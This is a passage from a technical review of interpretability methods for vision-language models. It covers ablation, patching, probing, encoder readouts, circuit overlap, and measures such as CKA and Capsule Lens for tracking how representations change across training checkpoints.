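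Blocking attention can also damage unrelated computation, because the remaining attention weights grow to compensate and later layers receive unusual inputs. Zhang measured this for 32 heads through which positions in the second drawing attend to the first. Blocking that attention lowered accuracy by 17.4 points on 500 squiggle items. But the length of the hidden state left its normal range for 49% of the items, and accuracy on the others fell by only 3.1 points. Zhang then kept the total attention on the first drawing the same but spread it evenly over all its positions. Accuracy fell by 17.2 points overall and by 18.0 points among items that stayed in the normal range. This is much better evidence than the blocking result that the model uses these heads to compare the drawings.

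A small drop in performance can be as misleading as a large one if the model has a backup pathway. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, switched off parts of self-attention in three VLMs with CLIP encoders. When the visual representations contained less contextual information, the language backbone largely compensated.

### Patching hidden states

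Patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. A researcher might save the state at one layer and position while the model processes a photograph of a blue shirt, then insert it there while the model processes a photograph of a yellow one. If the answer changes from "Yellow" to "Blue", the inserted state was enough to determine the answer. Such a change is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, because general damage would rarely produce that exact word.

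But the inserted state also encodes other information about the blue-shirt photograph, so the experiment does not isolate the direction that a probe found. Patching only part of the state is more specific, but Zhang warns that it can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use. The result also depends on the choice of second input and success measure.

Even when patching a component is enough to change a model's answer, the model may not need that component. Zhang fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on matching parts of objects in photographs, with small weight updates in all layers, and accuracy rose by 34.8 points. Inserting the trained model's attention patterns for the 32 heads into the original model recovered 34.5% of this gain. Putting the original patterns back into the trained model removed only 16.1% of the gain, because the trained model could still reach the right answer in other ways.

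### Diagrams with arrows

The diagram study by Yoshida and colleagues uses the same images for probing, question answering and an intervention. The eleven properties it covers concern the line between nodes A and B, node A itself, and two kinds of counting. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers before and after fine-tuning on 4,900 diagram questions.

| Property | Guessing | Original model | Backbone tuned | Encoder and backbone tuned |
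|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of node A | 12.5 | 95.5 | 99.0 | 93.5 |
| Shape of node A | 20.0 | 78.4 | 86.8 | 85.0 |
| Arrows into node A | 20.0 | 53.7 | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| Arrows out of node A | 20.0 | 40.6 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Colour of line A–B | 12.5 | 80.6 | 90.6 | 91.6 |
| Solid or dashed line | 50.0 | 85.7 | 91.1 | 91.5 |
| Whether A and B are joined | 50.0 | 81.2 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| Direction of arrow A–B | 50.0 | 53.9 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
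| Path from A to B via a third node | 50.0 | 55.9 | 59.1 | 68.0 |
| Number of nodes labelled A | 20.0 | 78.7 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Number of lines | 20.0 | 83.8 | 88.3 | 87.8 |

In the image encoder, probes recovered node A's properties and the two counts, more accurately in deeper layers. They could decode the properties near the node and the counts almost everywhere, including on blank background. Probes for the five properties that involve both A and B stayed near guessing in the encoder, and the scores at the backbone's image positions hardly changed from layer to layer. Probes could decode the arrow's direction only at the words that name the nodes and at later positions. It remained decodable there up to the last layer, yet the model got the direction right only 53.9% of the time. For paths, even the probes at text positions were only slightly better than guessing.

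Yoshida and colleagues count a probe as successful if its accuracy at any position exceeds chance. This is a lenient standard, and they report in their appendix that linear probes capture direction, existence and paths poorly. The evidence that the model encodes information it does not use is therefore reasonable for arrow direction but weak for paths.

At every image position where a probe had beaten guessing, they replaced the hidden state with an average over all images and positions, then compared the result with the same replacement at random positions. At the encoder's last layer, the targeted replacement lowered performance by 55.7 points more than the random one for node shape and 32.9 points more for line colour. Just before the last layer of the backbone, it made no difference for either property. Probes could still decode node shape from these late states, but the rest of the model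 no longer relied on them. A probe can therefore decode information that the model does not use at that point, even when the model answers correctly.

Replacing a whole hidden state removes more than the probed property. Near node A, it also removes the letter that identifies the node, so the test shows that these positions matter but not that the model uses the direction the probe found. The test is uninformative for arrow direction and paths because accuracy on them is already near chance (50%) and can't fall much further.

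For flowcharts, probes recovered every property from the encoder. At the text positions, however, they decoded arrow direction well only in the middle layers, and the model answered 50.0% of questions about arrow direction correctly.

Fine-tuning only the backbone raised the model's accuracy on arrow direction to 70.8%, while the probes' scores barely changed. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that much of the signal was present before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning made it usable, though they allow that the probes may have missed a change. Training data may explain why the signal was unused. They found only 646 examples whose text describes the direction of an arrow among LLaVA-1.5's 665,298 instruction-tuning examples. They had no instruction-tuning data to examine for Qwen3-VL, but LLaVA-1.5 also scored exactly 50.0% on this property.

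### Encoder readouts and full answers

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers an image encoder's output supports by itself with the answers the whole VLM gives. It uses four VLMs, each combining Vicuna with a different encoder: CLIP, the similar SigLIP, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and DINOv2, which learned from images without text. Each encoder has the same weights inside the VLM as it does alone.

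Most of the encoder tests involve no training. To match points across two photographs, for example, Fu and colleagues took the encoder's vector at the reference point and chose whichever of the four marked options had the most similar vector, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Depth was the exception, since it required a trained network on top of the encoder. The VLM received the same problems as multiple-choice questions. These are the accuracies with DINOv2:

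| Task | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM with blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Matching points in the same scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Matching art styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Finding the different 3D object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

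DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it was not the best on any. Fu and colleagues describe Vicuna as frozen in their four main models, which would mean that it had never been trained on images. But the encoder also beat the full model in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, where the encoder was trained together with the rest of the VLM.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where the failure occurs. The similarity test kept working on the hidden states at the image positions through the connector and most of the language backbone, so those layers had not destroyed the information, though there were some sharp drops in the last layer. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt helped only a little. Fine-tuning the backbone raised accuracy more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector on most tasks, and also increased attention to the marked points.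 They therefore attribute the failure to the backbone, which they say makes poor use of the visual information and inherits a preference for certain answer letters.

The blank-image results support part of this account, because the VLMs' distributions of answers were much the same with and without the image. But low accuracy doesn't always mean that a model ignores the image. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) describes VLMs that score below chance on some spatial questions and improve when a grey rectangle replaces the image, so the image had led them towards the wrong answer. The DINOv2 model also scored lower with the image than without it when matching points in the same scene, which might be another such case or might be random variation.

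The encoder test also has a large advantage in this comparison because it is given the exact locations of the reference point and the options, whereas the VLM has to find the dots, link each to its letter and compare them. The encoder's 81.9% shows that its vectors are good enough for matching, but it doesn't show that the VLM ever computed the match.

### Different circuits for images and text

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) examine why VLMs often do worse on an image than on a text with the same content. Given an object's position in a row, Gemma-3-12B named its colour correctly 76.1% of the time when the scene was described in text and 46.0% when it was shown in an image. Pixtral-12B, however, counted better in images than in lists of words.

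The study looks for circuits, small sets of attention heads and individual neurons that are enough to do a task. Let D be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a particular wrong one. To test a circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replace everything outside it with activations from a prompt that has a different answer, and compute

faithfulness = (D with the circuit − D with everything replaced) / (D of the full model − D with everything replaced)

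For five tasks and three models, the researchers kept the smallest circuits with a faithfulness above 80%. To compare the text and image circuits for a task, they divided the number of shared components by the total number of distinct components in the two circuits. They then rescaled the result so that 0% is the overlap expected of random circuits and 100% means the circuits are identical. The average overlap was 18%. It was 38% at the final position, where the model produces its answer, 12% at the positions of the question, and close to zero at the positions of the image or the corresponding text.

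Circuits with little overlap can still perform the same function. Faithfulness stayed high when Nikankin and colleagues swapped the question parts of the two circuits, or the answer parts, but fell to the level of random components when they swapped the parts that process the image or text itself. They conclude that the gap in accuracy comes mainly from how the models process visual tokens.

In deeper layers, the hidden states at image positions became more similar to those of the matching text. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that this happened too late, after information from the image had reached the question positions. They saved the image states from a later layer, ran the model again and inserted them at an earlier layer. For counting in Qwen2-VL-7B, for instance, they moved the states from around layer 20 to around layer 15. Accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 points across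 models and tasks, closing about 32% of the gap between image and text accuracy.

The patched states also pass through some layers twice, so the gain might come from extra computation. The same patching helped less on text prompts in about 79% of the settings, so extra computation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Repeating the patch up to ten times lowered accuracy in nearly every case, perhaps because the states became too different from those the layers received in training.

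The 4.6 points are probably an overestimate, because Nikankin and colleagues tried many pairs of layers and reported the best one for each model and task. On sentiment, with 245 images, Qwen2-VL's 2.1-point gain amounts to about five images and could easily result from this selection, but Pixtral's 17.8-point gain is too large to be explained this way. On 3,000 ordinary questions about photographs, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points, again using the best of several settings.

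### Why a correct probe can accompany a wrong answer

The squiggle task is the clearest case of a backbone that does not use information it encodes. The probe reads the same hidden state that produces the answer, so its higher accuracy does not come from reading a better location. Zhang also refitted the model's four letter scores to the correct answers, and the probe still led by 21.3 points, which rules out a simple preference for certain letters as the explanation. The probe does not seem to have learned to solve the task by itself either. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to match parts of similar objects in photographs, the same type of probe was no better than the refitted letter scores, within the margin of error.

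*VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers another reason for failures on squiggles: VLMs match things by name, and squiggles have no names. Teaching models arbitrary names for new shapes improved their answers. In Zhang's experiments, names made both the probe and the model more accurate, but the gap between their accuracies was almost the same for squiggles and shapes with ordinary names, differing by 1.8 points in Qwen3-VL-8B.

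The model fails at an earlier step when matching parts of similar objects, a task that Fu and colleagues also used. With the locations given, a readout from the image positions beat the probe at the answer position by 16.3 points. That probe scored 43.3%, close to the model's 43.8%. The visual tokens contain the information needed, but the backbone compares them poorly. This agrees with Fu and colleagues that the loss is in the backbone, but here the backbone fails to compute the answer rather than ignoring one it has computed.

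When Zhang trained only the weights that determine where the 32 comparison heads attend, accuracy on this task rose from 43.0% to 71.2%. Training 32 randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing the comparison heads.

The evidence that a signal arrives too late comes mainly from patching later states into earlier layers. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues similarly argue that a VLM must identify who or what is in a picture before it can recall facts about them. Yet Nikankin and colleagues found that giving earlier layers access to the late states improved factual recall by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. Timing explains part of the difference between images and text, but about two thirds of the gap remained after patching.

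The possibility that the probe learned the task itself is hardest to rule out for arrows in diagrams. A probe trained on labelled arrow directions may combine traces of the arrowhead and the two nodes that the backbone never combines. A control task would measure how much the probe can memorise, but not whether it combines these traces. Fine-tuning doesn't resolve this, because the tuned backbone has also learned from labelled arrow directions. But it makes a better test possible, because the tuned model's accuracy of 70.8% is high enough for a drop to be visible. Researchers could patch in the hidden state at the words "node B" from a diagram with the arrow reversed, restrict the patch to the direction in the hidden state that the original model's probe found, and see whether the tuned model reverses its answer.

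## Measuring change from one checkpoint to the next

A probe tracks one property that the researcher chose in advance, so measuring how much a layer changes as a whole requires a different method. Subtracting the hidden states that two checkpoints produce for the same photographs can be badly misleading, because training can move every vector without changing what the network computes.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) explains that a layer's outputs can change without affecting what the next layer computes from them. Suppose a layer outputs the vectors X, one row per image, and the next layer multiplies them by the weights W. If training turns X into XA, where A is any invertible matrix, such as a rotation, and turns W into A⁻¹W, the product is still XW.

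Four photographs with two-number hidden states are enough to show the problem:

| Photograph | Start | After a quarter turn | After a reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow shirt, indoors | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Yellow shirt, outdoors | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Blue shirt, indoors | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) |
| Blue shirt, outdoors | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) |

Subtracting each photograph's old vector from its new one gives a change of 3.2 for the quarter turn, which is more than the length of the vector itself (2.2), even though the distances between photographs stay the same. The reweighting does change those distances. At the start, photographs with the same shirt colour are closest together, and afterwards those with the same setting are.

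### Comparing arrangements

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the arrangement of the images at two checkpoints. The researcher subtracts the mean hidden state at each checkpoint and tabulates the dot product of every pair of images. If K is the table for one checkpoint and L the table for the other, the linear version of the measure is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

A value of 1 means that the two tables are proportional. In the example, a photograph's dot product at the start is 5 with itself, 3 with the photograph that shares its shirt colour, −3 with the one that shares its setting, and −5 with the one that shares neither. The quarter turn does not change these numbers, so CKA is 1. The reweighting swaps the 3 and the −3. Each of the four rows then adds 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32 to the numerator and 68 to each sum under the root, so CKA is 128/272, or about 0.47.

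Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, use only the nearest neighbours of each image. Their neighbourhood overlap is

χ = (1/N) Σᵢ (images among the k nearest to i in both spaces) / k

They used it to compare layers of image classifiers, but the formula works equally well for two checkpoints. With labels in place of the second space, it gives the share of an image's neighbours that belong to its own class. In the classifier ResNet152, this share rose from 0.10 to 0.72 over roughly the last ten layers. In the shirt example with k = 1, the overlap with the start is 1 after the quarter turn and 0 after the reweighting.

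Information imbalance adds a direction to the comparison. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, take each point's nearest neighbour in space A and look up its rank among the point's neighbours in space B:

Δ(A→B) ≈ (2/N) × (average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A)

A value of Δ(A→B) near 0 means closeness in A predicts closeness in B, and a value near 1 means it does not. If a training stage made a model discard the setting of a photograph and keep the shirt colour, Δ(before→after) would be low and Δ(after→before) would be high. CKA and neighbourhood overlap are symmetric, so they can't be used to distinguish such a loss from a gain. Two low values indicate equivalent spaces, two high values indicate independent ones, and two similar values in between mean the spaces share part of their information. Researchers have since applied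 the measure to VLMs before and after instruction tuning.

The quarter turn gives an imbalance of 2/4 = 0.5, the lowest possible with four photographs. After the reweighting, each photograph's old nearest neighbour ranks second, so the imbalance is 1 in both directions, as it would be for independent spaces. A new linear probe would still read both shirt colour and setting perfectly. The "information" in the measure's name refers to which images lie close together, and this can change completely while a property remains fully decodable.

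The table shows which changes affect each measure, assuming ordinary Euclidean distances between hidden states.

| Change to the hidden states | Subtraction | CKA | Neighbourhood overlap | Information imbalance | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same vector added to all | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Rotation | yes | no | no | no | no |
| All scaled by one factor | yes | no | no | no | no |
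| Some directions stretched more than others | yes | yes | usually | usually | hardly |
| Distances stretched, their order kept | yes | yes | no | no | possibly |

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) confirms that rotations leave neighbourhood overlap unchanged, while arbitrary linear maps do not. *Compressing local atomic neighbourhood descriptors* (2021) points out that changes of scale do not affect information imbalance, because it uses ranks. The last row of the table comes from *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which proves that CKA can differ between two spaces whose distances have the same order. For example, if four points on a line move from 0, 1, 3 and 7 to 0, 1, 10 and 100, every neighbour keeps its rank, but CKA falls to 0.90.

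CKA also needs many images, because it is biased upward when there are few. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors with p numbers each, its expected value is about p/(p + n), which is 0.98 for 100 images and 4,096 numbers. The bias is smaller in practice because real hidden states vary along far fewer directions than random vectors, but a high CKA from a few hundred images is still weak evidence that little has changed. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) deals with this bias.

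Hubs, which are points close to a large share of all the others, can distort measures based on neighbours. In the middle layers of ResNet152, Doimo and colleagues found a single image that appeared in 75,663 of 90,000 neighbourhoods. According to *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), a single outlier can become such a hub and reduce a neighbour-based score to almost zero.

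Like newly fitted probes, CKA ignores rotation, which is a drawback when later layers are frozen. If LLaVA-1.5's connector training applied the same rotation to every visual token, the frozen backbone would process the tokens differently, but CKA between the two checkpoints would still be 1. Comparing the vectors directly is informative during connector training.

### Capsule Lens

None of these measures identifies what changed. A reader cannot tell from a CKA of 0.47 that shirt colour lost influence and setting gained it. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the region each concept occupies and tracks that region from checkpoint to checkpoint.

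Their visual concepts come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have drawn and named boxes around objects. For each of 1,000 names, such as "zebra", they took the 100 images in which the box fills the largest share of the picture. They fitted a region to the hidden states of 50 of these images and tested it on the other 50. The region, called a capsule, has three parts:

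- The axis a is the average direction of the hidden states. Each vector is scaled to length 1, and the mean of the results is scaled to length 1 again.
- The span s is the largest cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, between the axis and any of the fitted vectors.
- The norm band runs from the length of the shortest fitted vector to that of the longest.

To track a concept, Tang and colleagues fit a new capsule at each checkpoint and compare it with one from a reference checkpoint. Axis drift is the cosine distance between the two axes. They also measure changes in the span and in the limits and width of the norm band. A curve shows how many images lie within each angle of the axis. For "stripes" in one CLIP encoder, it rises in two steps because the images form two clusters, which the span alone would not reveal.

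The first case study follows a CLIP model trained from scratch on three public sets of captioned images, at five blocks of the image encoder and six checkpoints. Epoch 10 is the reference because a randomly initialised model has no meaningful axes. In the final block, the average span fell from about 0.61 to 0.28, so the outermost image of a concept moved from about 67 degrees off the axis to about 44. The spans widened in blocks 2 to 8. The axes turned in every block, and the norm bands narrowed and moved towards shorter vectors.

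The second case study trained Qwen2-VL with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on OK-VQA, a set of questions about images that require outside knowledge. Training changed only small matrices added to the model's weights. Across five layers and five checkpoints, the changes were far smaller than in CLIP. The axes moved almost only in the last layer, by about 0.026 (13 degrees). The norm band there shrank within the first 50 steps and then stayed stable, while the axes kept turning until step 200. Because the study sampled only five layers, the change could have arisen in any layer after the fourth one sampled.

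The third case study concerns a text-only model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained by reinforcement learning on 500 school mathematics problems. Accuracy on new problems rose from 51.2% to 53.6%. Axis drift, averaged over 18 concepts such as addition and units of time, stayed below 0.000007 in every layer examined. The clearest change was in the last layer, where the span of "minute" fell from 0.711 to 0.594.

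Tang and colleagues interpret the "minute" result as a selective sharpening of one concept. But a span is the maximum angle from the axis, so a single example determines it. If the outermost of the 50 occurrences of "minute" moved seven degrees closer to the axis, the span would shrink by seven degrees while the axis hardly moved. Spans generally depend heavily on such extremes. When the researchers used the 95th percentile instead of the maximum, spans shrank to 71–83% of their original size. Plotting all 50 angles would show whether the whole concept had contracted.

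### Whether the drift belongs to the concept

In validation, the capsules contain on average 94.3% of the held-out examples of their concept, but almost any set of images would produce this number. If 50 fitted images and one new image come from the same source, the new one has a 1 in 51 chance of lying at the widest angle and a 2 in 51 chance of having the longest or shortest vector. If angle and length are independent, the new image falls inside the capsule with probability (50/51) × (49/51) = 0.942. The same calculation gives 0.89 for 25 fitted images and 0.97 for 100, and Tang and colleagues measured 0.878 and 0.971. High coverage therefore shows that the held-out images resemble the fitted ones, which would also be true of photographs picked at random.

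The separation score is more informative. It equals ρ⁺/(ρ⁺ + ρ⁻), where ρ⁺ is the share of a concept's held-out images that fall inside its capsule and ρ⁻ is the share of other images that do. A capsule that does not distinguish the concept from other images scores 0.5.

| Component | Coverage | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, image encoder | 0.941 | 0.551 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, image encoder | 0.941 | 0.533 |
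| Qwen2-VL-2B, image encoder | 0.946 | 0.504 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, backbone | 0.947 | 0.507 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, image encoder (patches) | 0.934 | 0.506 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, connector | 0.943 | 0.503 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, backbone | 0.943 | 0.505 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, word groups in text | 0.950 | 0.786 |

For LLaVA-1.5's connector, these averages imply that a typical capsule contains about 93% of the images that do not show its concept and 94% of those that do. A capsule for "zebra" would therefore contain most images, whether or not they showed a zebra. Even in the better of the two CLIP encoders, it would contain roughly three quarters of the images without zebras. A linear probe might still find zebras easily, because it can use a direction along which zebra images differ slightly from others, while a capsule is centred on everything that zebra images have in common.

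Drift is hard to interpret because a concept's axis can turn even when nothing specific to that concept has changed. The axis is the concept's average direction, m + d, where m is the average over all images and d is what distinguishes the concept. If m is much longer than d, all the axes point in nearly the same direction and turn together whenever m does. A rotation of the whole space would also turn them all. In the shirt example, the quarter turn gives the "yellow" axis a drift of 1, although the arrangement of the photographs has not changed.

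The CLIP results fit this explanation. Summed over the five blocks, axis drift was between 2.88 and 2.92 for the 20 concepts that moved most, and between 2.36 and 2.46 for the 20 that moved least. In the final block, the plotted concepts all drifted by 0.65 to 0.87, and all their spans narrowed. Tang and colleagues describe the change as broad rather than selective. A rotation preserves angles, so it cannot explain the narrower spans, but adding a large vector to every image's representation could. In several fully trained image encoders, separation rises towards the last layers, so part of the contraction may well come from the concepts themselves.

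In Qwen2-VL's last layer, the plotted drifts were also similar, from 0.018 to 0.033. For comparison, the researchers fitted two capsules to separate sets of images of the same concept and measured the distance between their axes. This distance averaged 0.014 across all models with 50 images per set, so the drift after reinforcement learning is less than twice the difference that results from choosing different images. If the same images were used throughout, most of that sampling error would cancel and the drift would be real for those images, but it could still be common to all images.

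Two more comparisons would help settle the matter. The first is to fit a capsule to 100 random photographs and use its drift as the baseline that a concept's drift has to exceed. The second is to measure drift after subtracting the mean of all images at each checkpoint and rotating one set of hidden states to best align with the other.

### Confounds in a series of checkpoints

Even a well-chosen measure shows only that two checkpoints differ. Tang and colleagues treat their case studies as sources of hypotheses and leave open whether the patterns hold for other random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the data. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language VLM for cybersecurity. The developers planned to run each training phase with four seeds but ran each only once, because one phase alone took about two weeks on two A100 processors. The public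 checkpoints also include a phase with faults caused by resuming an interrupted run, which the developers detected from the size of the weights. A researcher unaware of such a fault might mistake its effect for a step in learning.

The spacing of checkpoints limits which changes are visible. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that in Pythia, a family of text-only language models, the output vocabulary matrix reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Twenty evenly spaced checkpoints would miss this, since the first would come at 5%. When checkpoints are unevenly spaced, a larger difference across one interval does not mean that the model was changing faster. If checkpoints exist for steps 1,000, 2,000, 64,000 and 128,000, for example, the last interval contains 64 times as many updates as the first.

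Developers also change the data between stages, and in VLMs they often change the set of trainable weights at the same time. A jump at the boundary between LLaVA-1.5's two stages could come from the new questions, from unfreezing the backbone, or from both.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, is perhaps the easiest confound to overlook. Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, examined OLMo 2 1B, a text-only model from Ai2 with 267 public checkpoints. They recorded hidden states at 30 of these checkpoints for words in 358 example sentences, covering different senses of "break", "cut", "run" and "play". They then compared how the hidden states cluster, using a topological summary that does not depend on the hidden states' overall scale.

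During the long first stage of training, the clustering moved irregularly away from that of the untrained model. In the second stage, Ai2 produced three models, each time lowering the learning rate steadily to zero, and then averaged them. The checkpoints differed from one another while the learning rate was high, but their structure converged as it approached zero.

The convergence may mark the point when the model's concepts settle, but smaller updates could also explain it, as with LLaVA-1.5's declining learning rate. Large updates keep pushing the weights back and forth, so a checkpoint saved at a high learning rate partly reflects where the weights happened to be at that step. Each of the three repeats also contributed only five checkpoints. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare checkpoints saved at the same learning rate, or train each checkpoint briefly while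 lowering the rate to zero before measuring.

To test the effect of the learning rate, He and colleagues trained three models of 31 million parameters from the same initial weights on the same data in the same order, multiplying only the output matrix's learning rate by 0.25, 1 or 4. With a higher rate, the matrix developed earlier and the models' answers caught up sooner with what a probe could decode, while the final loss hardly changed. When an ability appears can therefore depend on a training setting that has little effect on the model's final performance.

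That experiment also exposes a confound in dating abilities by a model's answers. The score of a token is the dot product of the hidden state h and that token's row w in the output matrix. Between two checkpoints it changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

so a better answer can come from a new hidden state, a new output matrix or both. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", a hidden state from an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B favours "is" with the output matrix of that checkpoint, but "are" with the final one. In LLaVA-1.5, the output matrix is frozen during connector training, so the problem arises only once instruction tuning begins.

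### What dense text-model series make possible

Public text-only models offer much denser records of training than most VLMs. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), Pythia has 154 checkpoints up to step 143,000, with many in the earliest steps and one every 1,000 steps after that. Its models come in many sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. Ai2's Olmo 3 has checkpoints from three successive training stages, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses about 40 of them.

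Researchers can use such series to detect changes that reverse. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured how many directions the hidden states of OLMo and Pythia models effectively use. This effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction. It fell quickly at first, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again, while the training loss went down almost steadily. The pattern appeared in both families, at different sizes and in intermediate layers. Comparing only two checkpoints could show a rise, a fall or no change, depending on which two were available. The initial fall coincides with the learning rate ramping up, so the schedule may cause part of it.

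Researchers can also check whether separate runs agree. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from four families on 91 simple tasks, using about 20 checkpoints per model. They recorded the order in which each model reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks, and these orders had an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. The models agreed this closely even though their training data differed, in one case between mostly code and mostly ordinary text. This is better evidence of a general order than a single run could give. But the agreement disappeared when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score, so it depends partly on how researchers define learning a task.

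A long series of checkpoints can show whether hidden states keep changing after performance has levelled off. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) found that OLMo-1B's accuracy on grammatical agreement mostly stopped improving after 33 billion tokens of training, while its middle-layer activations continued to change up to 3 trillion. The paper measured this change by the cosine similarity of the activations, which a rotation can lower even if the sentences stay in the same arrangement relative to each other. Rotation doesn't affect CKA, so computing it on the same checkpoints would show how much of the late change affects that arrangement.

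A few VLM releases come closer to this standard. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open multimodal model whose developers published major intermediate checkpoints and one for each stage of post-training, along with the data and code. But such a release covers only one or two model sizes, with one run each. For small models, researchers can repeat the training themselves. Five runs of LLaVA-1.5's connector training with different seeds would take little more than a day on one machine. Researchers could then use the CKA between two seeds at the same step as a baseline for the CKA between two steps of one run.

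## Contrastive training of the image encoder

Most VLM developers start from an image encoder that is already trained, so checkpoints from the VLM's own training cannot show how the encoder learned to represent images. CLIP and many similar models learned this during contrastive training.

A contrastive model's image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into one vector of length 1. For a batch of N image-caption pairs with image vectors x and caption vectors y, the loss is

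L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ (ln pᵢ + ln qᵢ)

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ)

qᵢ = exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ · yᵢ / τ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of picking the right caption for image i from the batch, and qᵢ is the probability of picking the right image for caption i. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. CLIP learns τ along with the weights, and τ fell from 0.07 to 0.01 during training, as Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) report in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*.

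Suppose a batch contains photographs of a dog, a bus and a puppy, with these dot products:

| Photograph | "a dog on grass" | "a red bus" | "a puppy outdoors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Bus | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Puppy | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the right caption gets a probability of 0.88 for the dog image and almost 1 for the bus, but only 0.12 for the puppy, because "a dog on grass" is slightly more similar to the puppy image. The loss is 0.65, mostly from the puppy. At a temperature of 0.07, the puppy's caption would get 0.40. The loss depends only on the differences between similarities, so adding 0.5 to all nine would leave it unchanged.

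*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CLIP as arguably the default image encoder for VLMs. Contrastive training needs only captions from the web, not hand-made labels, and the resulting encoders transfer well to many tasks. They also tend to represent what captions mention. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) trained five contrastive models on synthetic digits that varied in colour, thickness and other properties. For each model, they chose one property that every caption mentioned, and the model's vectors distinguished that property most strongly. Web captions usually name the main object and leave out most of its attributes, which may explain why most public contrastive models separate objects better than attributes.

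### The gap between image and text vectors

The loss is lowest when each image vector coincides with its caption's vector, but trained models don't reach this state. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy completely separate regions. They called this the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the mean image vector and the mean text vector. For 5,000 captioned photographs, the distance was 0.82.

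Part of the gap between image and text vectors exists before training. An untrained network maps almost all inputs to vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. In a randomly initialised ResNet, the vectors for two images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights therefore start out in two different narrow cones. Liang and colleagues also trained two small CLIP models. In one, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors before training, and the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75. They concluded that both initialisation and the loss contribute to the gap.

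Later work puts more emphasis on the loss. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the differences in data and initialisation, found that a gap still formed, and proposed the name "contrastive gap". Mager and colleagues ran a similar test with two encoders that had identical initial weights, using pairs made by randomly altering the same handwritten digit in two ways. At a temperature of 0.01, the two encoders' mean vectors ended up 0.75 apart, and a linear probe always identified which encoder a vector came from. At 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07 and the probe's accuracy was close to chance.

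The three photographs illustrate their explanation. The puppy's caption is ranked second, and at a low temperature this error adds a lot to the loss. If training cannot correct the ranking, it can still reduce the loss by making all the similarities more alike. Halving every difference in the table lowers the loss from 0.65 to 0.51 at a temperature of 0.01, but raises it from 0.56 to 0.73 at 0.07. Captions that are almost equally similar to every image must lie in a tight cluster, and Mager and colleagues argue that this cluster ends up far from the images.

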